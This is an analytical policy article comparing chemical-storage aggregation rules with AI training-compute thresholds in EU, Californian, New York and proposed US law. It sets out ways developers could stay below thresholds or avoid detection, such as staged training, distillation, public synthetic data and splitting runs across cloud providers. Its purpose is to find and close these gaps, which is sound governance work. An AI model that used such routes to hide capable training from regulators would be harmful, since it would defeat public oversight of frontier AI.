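EPA adds up the quantities in connected and co-located vessels to decide whether its rule covers a process. If the process is covered, the operator must estimate how far a worst-case release could reach, and for that estimate EPA counts only the quantity in one vessel or pipe. This holds even if only a closed valve separates two vessels, according to EPA. The amount that could drain from connected equipment isn't counted. EPA's *Do quantities in co-located vessels have to be aggregated* applies the same one-vessel limit to vessels that are merely close together.

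The vessel in question is the one whose failure would have the furthest-reaching effects. EPA notes that it could be smaller than others on the site if it is hotter, at higher pressure or nearer the site boundary.

Suppose four connected tanks hold 2,000 pounds of chlorine each. EPA counts all 8,000 pounds toward its threshold of 2,500, but the worst case is a release of 2,000 pounds, the contents of one tank. That release reaches 3 miles in open country, compared with 5.9 miles if one tank held all 8,000 pounds.

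The worst case does not add up all the vessels because EPA's definition of a worst-case release refers to "a vessel or process line failure". The two quantities also have different purposes. The coverage total identifies processes where a serious accident is possible, so it makes sense to include everything that might take part. The worst case gives emergency planners a standard distance. Operators must assume the release happens, whatever its cause or probability, and EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms that they need not model how one release would affect another. If the worst case also included every vessel, operators would have to report the loss of an entire process, however unlikely.

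EPA also lets operators use a written limit on a vessel's contents to reduce the worst-case quantity. It says such limits have been reliable and that it wanted to encourage operators to keep less in each vessel.

The single-vessel rule also has a drawback, because splitting an inventory can reduce the duties that apply to it. A process can qualify for EPA's lightest programme level if its worst-case release would not reach any members of the public and it meets the other criteria. If the 50,000 pounds of propane is a quarter of a mile from houses and is not exempt as fuel, it cannot qualify in one tank but could in four connected tanks, because the worst case for each reaches only 0.19 miles. The four tanks still count as 50,000 pounds when deciding whether the rule covers the process, and a fire could still spread from one tank to the next.

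Sites that store many small containers have the same problem. For the two racks of hydrogen fluoride cylinders in its example, OSHA counts all 1,920 pounds because one fire could engulf all the cylinders. If EPA's rule covered them, the worst case would be the 80 pounds in one cylinder. According to the consultancy Primatech, EPA asked in the Federal Register (2014) whether operators should have to add up the contents of some or all of the small containers stored together. In its answer on connected vessels, last updated in May 2025, EPA still counts only one vessel.

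### When splitting makes a site safer

The case for splitting is strongest when the inventory is a toxic gas, homes are some distance away, and the tanks are far enough apart that one fire cannot reach them all. A smaller release may then not reach the homes, or may be too dilute to kill by the time it does. The case is weakest for a flammable gas on a cramped site, where each added tank creates more places for gas to leak and leaves less space between tanks.

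Not every split adds tanks, though. If an operator removes the pipe between two existing tanks, an accident has one less route to spread. This reduces the danger as long as workers don't replace the pipe with a hose. Selling one of the tanks to another company and leaving the pipe in place changes the legal status but none of the quantities in the model.

Falling below the threshold can itself raise p, because the operator may then drop the safety programme. If the programme had been preventing a third of tank failures, dropping it would make failures 50 percent more common, the increase used in the table. Then a would have to be at least about 1.3 for four tanks to be no worse than one, even if a failure could not spread between tanks. By EPA's figures, a is lower than that for both chlorine and propane when people are spread evenly around the site. An operator who splits a stock for safety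 would have good reason to keep testing the valves and training the staff afterwards.

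## What do AI laws count towards a training-compute threshold?

Some AI laws also impose duties at a set quantity, but they count the arithmetic used to train a model instead of tonnes of a substance. This training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger, much as chemical rules use tonnage. They like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

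Chemical thresholds apply to the largest amount present at any one time, while training compute is a running total that never falls. If the law adds training sessions together, ten small sessions on one model count for as much as one large session with the same total compute.

### Estimating the number

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a developer trains it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the standard estimate:

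training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and 38 percent of the American threshold of 10^26.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that speed for 69 days, they also perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025) describes both an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

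The formula leaves out the compute used to generate text, which is about two operations per parameter for each token. Developers now use a lot of compute this way, for example to write synthetic training data for another model, or in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training favours the ones that score well. The total therefore depends on which of these activities the law counts.

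### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the Seveso directive, by contrast, an operator with 11 tonnes of chlorine can't avoid the rules by arguing that its chlorine is less dangerous than usual.

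The EU counts compute from a broad range of activities towards its threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training (the long first stage of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later training for particular tasks or behaviour), and a recital of the AI Act names the same three.

Including synthetic data can decide the result. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on them:

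Writing the data: 2 × 1 trillion × 5 trillion = 10^25

Training the smaller model: 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion = 1.5 × 10^24

The total is 1.15 × 10^25, just over the threshold, and most of it comes from the larger model. Without the synthetic data, the smaller model would be at 15 percent of the threshold.

This example is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. As Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines, the count for a distilled model also includes the compute used to train the original. If the larger model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would add 9 × 10^25 and bring the smaller model's total to about 10^26. The same applies to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. The law firm discusses this for the lower threshold, which is for being a general-purpose model at all, but both thresholds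 use cumulative training compute, so the same count should apply to both. The count could be hard to carry out, since a company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

Training compute is added up for each model. The guidelines treat a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including any later development by the same provider or on its behalf, so a provider can't restart the count by renaming an updated version.

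The rule is more lenient for a company that modifies someone else's model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that becomes a provider this way has to comply at once, without the extra time the Act gives to models on the market before 2 August 2025.

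A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^26. A relative test sensibly spares companies that make minor adjustments, but it also lets a modifier use more compute when the original model is larger, which is odd if the danger depends on the total.

The 10^25 threshold was still in place when the Commission issued the guidelines in July 2025, and the Act lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, without new legislation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, rose from 10^22 FLOP in an earlier working paper to 10^23 in the final guidelines. The final threshold comes with a condition about the kinds of output the model can generate.

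### California counts the model and the company's revenue

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations closes a small gap, because some chips can do part of the training in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would leave out.

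The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Compute counts wherever the chips are located, so if a developer does half the training in Texas and half in Norway, both halves count.

Two pieces of training are counted together when the second starts from the parameters the first produced. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then trains its successor from scratch with another 8 × 10^25. Neither is a frontier model. If the successor instead continues from the first model's parameters, its total is 1.6 × 10^26 and the law applies. The inherited parameters connect the two training runs much as a pipe between two tanks causes their contents to be added together under the OSHA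 rule.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seveso summation rule. A developer could train ten unrelated models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, 9 × 10^26 in all, without any of them counting as a frontier model. This makes some sense because the capabilities of separate models don't necessarily add up the way the chlorine in separate tanks does.

The definition also doesn't mention synthetic data. In the earlier example, California would probably count only the 1.5 × 10^24 operations used to train the smaller model, not the 10^25 used to write its training data. A regulator could argue that writing the data was part of the "original training run", because California's wording, unlike the EU's, is unclear on this point.

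A frontier developer is anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Duties can therefore begin before the running total reaches 10^26, much as a Seveso operator must notify the authority before its stock reaches a planned peak.

It is less clear who is covered when two unrelated companies work on one model. Suppose the first trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and the second adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the modified model seems to be a frontier model. But the statute's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, and neither company reaches 10^26 on its own, so there may be a frontier model without a frontier developer. In the EU, the original model would already be far above the threshold, but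 the second company would probably not become a provider, because it used only 22 percent as much compute as the first.

Most of California's duties depend on revenue as well as compute. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model it releases. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a lighter reporting duty for developers that reach only the compute threshold.

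OSHA adds together the chemicals held by affiliates, while California adds together their revenue, so a corporate group can't avoid California's main duties by putting its research in a subsidiary with no sales. Separate models trained by two subsidiaries still count separately. California's two tiers differ by revenue, unlike the Seveso tiers, and revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork than to how much harm its model could do.

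The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

### What happened to New York's distillation clause

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, was stricter about distillation. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these if its own compute cost more than $5 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* gives the definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

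The clause made the smaller model a frontier model because it was distilled from the larger one, subject to the $5 million minimum, whereas the EU's count adds the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. Nobody therefore had to know exactly how many operations it had taken to train the larger model. The words "similar capabilities" would probably have caused disputes, since a distilled model can match the original at programming but be much worse at chemistry.

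The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the test based on training cost. The law now covers a distilled model only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations under California's counting method.

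The amendment also dropped a test that added up compute spending across models. The original law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on the compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total across its frontier models. This test decided only which companies were covered, not which models. New York now uses California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue.

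New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### The computing cluster of 2023

The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models above that figure, and it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower figure resembles the separate thresholds that the Seveso directive sets for especially dangerous substances.

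The order also had a hardware threshold, which covered any computing cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected" by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster at that capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of full speed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so this definition no longer has legal effect.

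The order's definition of a computing cluster is still the closest that American AI policy has come to the chemical definition of a process. Both definitions use proximity and physical connection to decide which pieces of equipment to count together, but the OSHA and EPA rules require only one of the two, while the order required both. Two tanks a kilometre apart are therefore one process if a pipe connects them, whereas two data centres that far apart were separate clusters even with a very fast cable between them.

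Proximity also matters for different reasons in the two definitions. Tanks close together can catch fire together. Machines training a single model exchange data constantly, and distance slows the exchange, so they are easier to use together in one building. Unlike the fire risk, this reason for requiring a single data centre becomes weaker if developers find ways to train across distant sites.

The order was better drafted than the OSHA standard on indirect links. Its word "transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. The OSHA standard doesn't specify whether indirect links count, and the appeals court in *Wynnewood* left the question open.

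The order also counted a cluster's computing capacity, whether or not anyone used it, whereas EPA doesn't count the empty part of a tank. Counting capacity made sense as an early warning, since an owner can start using idle chips at once, but the order also covered clusters that might never train a large model.

### The bills before Congress

On 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of them is law.

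The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed definitions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it, so the definitions may have changed. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's law. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or started to train, such a model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets this definition. Since that quantity includes the original run, the bill seems more likely than California's law to cover the second company in the earlier example.

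The bill then sorts developers by money over the preceding 36 months, checked on the first day of each month:

- A large frontier developer has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large one has revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Both figures include affiliates. A company with $20 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending each year would be a large developer, although its revenue is only 4 percent of what California and New York require. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a test based only on revenue would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The July text only partly fixes this, because a developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

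The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. Each of its three alternatives refers to control "through an intermediary" or "through such intermediary". Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly but includes one owned through a holding company. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a few extra words would fix it.

A more serious problem is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Under the bill, officials must consider advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise the threshold, if ordinary developers start to reach it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. If officials concluded that the threshold should be lowered to 5 × 10^25, they would have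 to ask Congress to change it.

The other two proposals would make it more important whether a developer is above or below a threshold. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that miscounts its compute may have failed to publish some documents under SB 53, but under a licensing law it may have released a model illegally. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the three bills would create but don't give a compute threshold for any of them.

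The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The announcement of its outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) mentions "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but doesn't define either by a number of operations or dollars. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

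Compute is an obvious candidate for such an input. A compute limit of that kind would have to count more than the present laws do, because developers also use compute for experiments and for models they never release. It would then most naturally apply to the total used by a company, or by a company and its affiliates, over a period such as a year.

### The counting rules side by side

The table leaves out the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. The FRONTIER Act entry follows the July 2026 text.

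| Rule and compute threshold | What is added | Unit of aggregation | Who must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: above 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model | One model, from the start of its large pre-training run | The provider, and a company whose modification uses more than a third of the original compute |
| California, SB 53: above 10^26 operations | The original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | One model, including the earlier model it builds on | Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model; most duties require revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
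| New York, amended RAISE Act, from 2027: above 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill: above 10^26 operations | As in California, with "substantial" in place of "material" modifications | As in California | Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model; higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over 36 months, with affiliates |
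| 2023 executive order, models, revoked: above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Operations used to train the model | One model | Companies developing such a model |
| 2023 executive order, clusters, revoked: 10^20 operations per second | The theoretical maximum capacity of the machines | Machines in one data centre joined by fast links | Companies acquiring, developing or possessing such a cluster |

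## Can splitting or distillation keep an AI model below a threshold, and do the chemical rules offer a remedy?

A developer that wants to keep a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could train it in stages, merge parts trained separately, spread the work over several sites, or distil a larger model. Each method works only if the law excludes some of the compute or the regulator cannot see it.

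### Successive stages and successive developers

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, pauses, and then continues from the same parameters with another 9 × 10^24. Each stage is at 90 percent of the EU threshold of 10^25, and together they come to 1.8 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat both stages as part of one model, so the provider has to count them together. California and New York would also add them together, but their threshold is 10^26.

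*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that the American executive order of 2023 did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. The newer laws have closed this gap. The closest chemical counterpart is again a pair of tanks joined by a pipe.

The result is less certain when a second, independent company does the later training. If it also uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it matches the original developer's compute and far exceeds the one-third at which a modifier normally becomes a provider. The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any parameters a model starts from, so the second company's total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

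A smaller second stage could fall outside the rules. If the second company adds 2.7 × 10^24, the model's total is 1.17 × 10^25. The first company never crossed the threshold, and the second would not normally become a provider because it used only 30 percent of the original compute. If four companies each added this amount in turn, the total would reach 1.98 × 10^25, and none of them would meet the one-third test. This chain is hypothetical, and the Commission calls the test only indicative. The companies would also have to be truly independent of the original provider.

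The Commission chose a relative test because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. This doesn't explain why several large modifications in a row should go uncounted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derived the figure from published scaling results, in which about 14.4 percent more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise. A European rule with the same figure would count every company in the chain.

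*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which resembles OSHA's rule on affiliated employers. It would let developers leave out models that others have released openly, since anyone can use those, but not models they released themselves in, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero.

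### Parts trained separately and merged

Developers can combine two models by merging or averaging their parameters. The Commission counts the training compute of everything that goes into the merged model, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a model that counts as at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The nearest chemical case is propane and butane, which EPA counts separately when they are in separate vessels and together once the operator blends them.

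Unlike the European wording, New York's amended law doesn't settle whether both original training runs count when two models are merged. The text published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run and later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A merger has two preceding models, and the merging itself takes very little compute. A regulator could argue that both original runs count.

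Adding the two runs in full may overstate what the merged model can do, since models trained on similar text have learned many of the same things. With another technique, model expansion, the compute count understates what the model can do. The developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. With a saving of 50 percent, a model that would otherwise take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes 6 × 10^24, and the EU has no rule that adds the saving back.

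Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24. Much of their evidence comes from small, older models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the saving could be quite different for a model near the threshold. Regulators would also need a new figure for each technique, and developers invent techniques faster than the EU revises annexes.

### One run over several sites

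Dividing a training run among data centres does not reduce the total that counts under the law in Europe or California. It could matter only under a rule that counts hardware at one place, like the executive order's definition of a computing cluster.

Splitting a training run can, however, make it harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel with different cloud providers, so that each provider sees only a customer with modest computing needs. The machines still have to combine their results, but newer methods let them do so less often. Those that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A regulator might look for the traffic between sites, but would need the cloud providers to share information, and the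 developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. This evidence shows that the method works, but not that anyone has used it to hide a run large enough to be regulated. The paper still warns that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically within a decade. It also cites the more sceptical view that controlling AI compute would require controlling distributed computing in general, and that this is unrealistic.

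*The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could restrain dangerous training if developers could use many small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could limit the memory of such clusters, or monitor smaller ones, which would be more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Chemical inspectors have a much easier task because a stockpile, such as 12 tonnes of chlorine, is still on the site when they arrive.

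The closest chemical counterpart to training a model across several sites is storing a chemical in tanks that are far apart. OSHA and EPA count such tanks separately because one accident is unlikely to release everything in them. But a model trained at ten sites is as capable as the same model trained at one, so a law on AI models has no reason to count the sites separately.

### Distillation in numbers

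Suppose a company has a model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The company uses this model as a teacher, which writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them:

Training the student: 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10^23

Writing the data: 2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion = 3 × 10^24

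The student's training alone is at 9 percent of the European threshold. The result then depends on what else the law counts.

| What counts towards the student's total | FLOP | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9 × 10^23 | 9% |
| The same, plus writing the 5 trillion tokens | 3.9 × 10^24 | 39% |
| The same, if the teacher writes 50 trillion tokens and the company keeps the best tenth | 3.09 × 10^25 | 309% |
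| The student's training, writing 5 trillion tokens, and the teacher's own training | 2.19 × 10^25 | 219% |

The Commission counts the compute used to generate data that is not publicly accessible, including text the developer discards. The second and third rows therefore follow the European method, and a company that discards more than about two-thirds of its teacher model's output would cross the threshold.

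The teacher's training compute does not count toward a distilled model's total, because the annex to the Commission's guidelines lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that providers may leave out. The 50-billion-parameter model in the earlier synthetic-data example therefore stays at 1.15 × 10^25 instead of rising to about 10^26. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as adding the original model's compute after distillation, which conflicts with the annex. The law firm's reading seems right for quantization, because a quantized model is built from the original's parameters, and the Commission counts the compute behind those.

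When a company distils its own model, it is not certain that the student stays below the threshold. Another paragraph of the guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and the next begins, and says that the Commission understands "model" broadly. The Commission could argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher, which would put the student above the threshold whatever its own count. But the exemption for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which weighs against that argument.

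The exemption for public data is a clearer gap. If the company publishes the 5 trillion tokens before training on them, it can leave out the compute used to generate them, and the student's total falls from 39 to 9 percent of the threshold. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This makes sense for data that someone else generated years ago, but not for a company's own recent output. The six-month exception that Casper and colleagues propose would close this gap too.

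The California and New York rules do not mention the teacher model, so a student model is a frontier model only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only the student. They would extend the duties to every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the teacher is released. New York's original law had such a clause. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that it would impose the full set of duties on a startup with only $30 million in capital. But Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the main duties fell on large developers, a category that then required spending more than $100 million on compute. The startup could not have spent that much, nor would it meet the revenue test that replaced the spending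 test.

Distillation has no close counterpart in the chemical rules. The nearest is probably a driver diluting hydrogen peroxide before it reaches the tank, so that none of it counts toward the threshold even though all the peroxide is still there. But dilution makes the peroxide less dangerous, while a good student model may be nearly as capable as its teacher.

### How much capability a student inherits

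Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at a factor of up to about ten. They mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which took a fiftieth of the compute of the model it was distilled from. But a student model that takes a tenth of its teacher's compute represents a tenfold saving only if it performs as well. In the one comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

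The evidence on reasoning is more favourable to distillation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that training a student model on a larger model's worked solutions preserves performance while avoiding much of the compute that reinforcement learning requires. It adds that researchers still know little about when this method outperforms ordinary fine-tuning with the same compute.

Reported development costs can also mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 relied heavily on distillation from a stronger model, R1, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1. A developer therefore cannot obtain such a model for $6 million unless someone has already paid to train the stronger one.

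If distillation cuts the compute needed by as much as a factor of ten, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the European threshold for distilled models to 10^24 FLOP. The student in the table would be below that threshold if only its own training counted, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but above it if the compute used to generate its training data counted too. The proposal therefore works only alongside a rule on synthetic data. If the reduction is closer to a factor of 2.5, a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and the student would be just under it even with the data generation included.

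### Compute spent when people use the model

A developer can also train a smaller model and have it use more compute on each question, for instance by writing out more reasoning or by trying many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European threshold, the American one of 2023 and Britain's emerging rules all omit this inference compute, and argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

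Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on a request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute on a request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using 1,000 times as much compute on each request.

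However, every request then costs 1,000 times as much, while a developer pays for training only once. This makes the method unattractive for a chatbot with millions of users, but less so for somebody who needs a few very good answers, such as a plan for a cyberattack. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) expects diminishing returns from both training and inference, though it allows that inference compute might be different in kind.

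*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute per request, so that multiplying either one raises the score. If regulators simply added the two quantities, the request would barely affect the total, because it might use 10^14 FLOP compared with 10^24 for training. The Seveso summation rule also puts different contributions on one scale, but it adds fractions rather than logarithms.

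The directive offers a closer parallel in its treatment of o-xylene, which counts 500 times as much above its boiling point as in ambient storage. There too, how much the material counts depends on how the operator uses it. But unlike a plant operator, who controls the temperature, the developer of a downloadable model does not control how long other people run it.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

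Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, wrote early on that better algorithms would gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They proposed the threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best options available.

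The practical arguments for a compute threshold are still good. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, and that the EU review the threshold regularly.

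Defenders could also reply that distillation needs a teacher model. If the best students come from teachers above the threshold, regulators have already had a chance to examine the capability in the teacher. This reply is strong when one company trains both models. It is weaker when another company trains the student, or when the teacher's developer never had to report the teacher. In either of those cases, the student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

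Regular reviews would not resolve the conflict over where to set the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising it would spare models that are no longer exceptional, but would also make it easier for a distilled or heavily used model to stay below it. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) concludes that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and small specialised models improve.

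### Capability, companies and money as alternatives

European law already has a test based on capability, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A student model that matched the most advanced models would therefore be subject to the same duties at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. In practice, its provider has less reason to report it, because under the 2025 guidelines only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify.

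The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could do so for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because of the kind of data the model takes in and produces. The Australian regulator has a similar power over chemical sites below the threshold. Both authorities have to know about a model or site before they can use these powers.

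A second alternative is to write statutes that cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and suggest annual spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. A company that trained ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then have a single total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would gain no advantage by dividing its work among models.

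This resembles the Seveso directive's move from single installations to the whole establishment. It has the same weakness, because independent companies still count separately. A small firm that distils a capable model cheaply would escape the duties, as it can escape most of those in California and New York, whose laws combine compute with revenue. A large firm would have duties even in a year when it trained nothing dangerous.

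Casper and colleagues would keep the compute threshold but add an independent cost threshold, so that reaching either one triggers the duties. Text written by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while text written by people is expensive but uses little, so a developer that avoids one threshold tends to move towards the other. New York's original law covered an ordinary frontier model only if it met both a compute and a cost test, which made it easier to stay outside the law's scope.

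### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Researchers usually compare split training runs with financial structuring, in which a criminal divides a payment into sums too small for a bank to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes that comparison. The parallels with tanks, pipes and blended gases are inferences from the wording of the two sets of laws.

The chemical rules fit AI models poorly, first because training compute measures a different kind of quantity. A chlorine inventory is the amount present at one moment, and a tonne in one tank cannot also be in another, whereas training compute records past computation that can count towards many models. If twenty students learned from the same teacher and each had to count the teacher's 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the twenty totals would together include 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that happened once. This is not necessarily wrong,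 since each student may be dangerous by itself, but each total would then describe the training that led to a model more than anything its developer holds.

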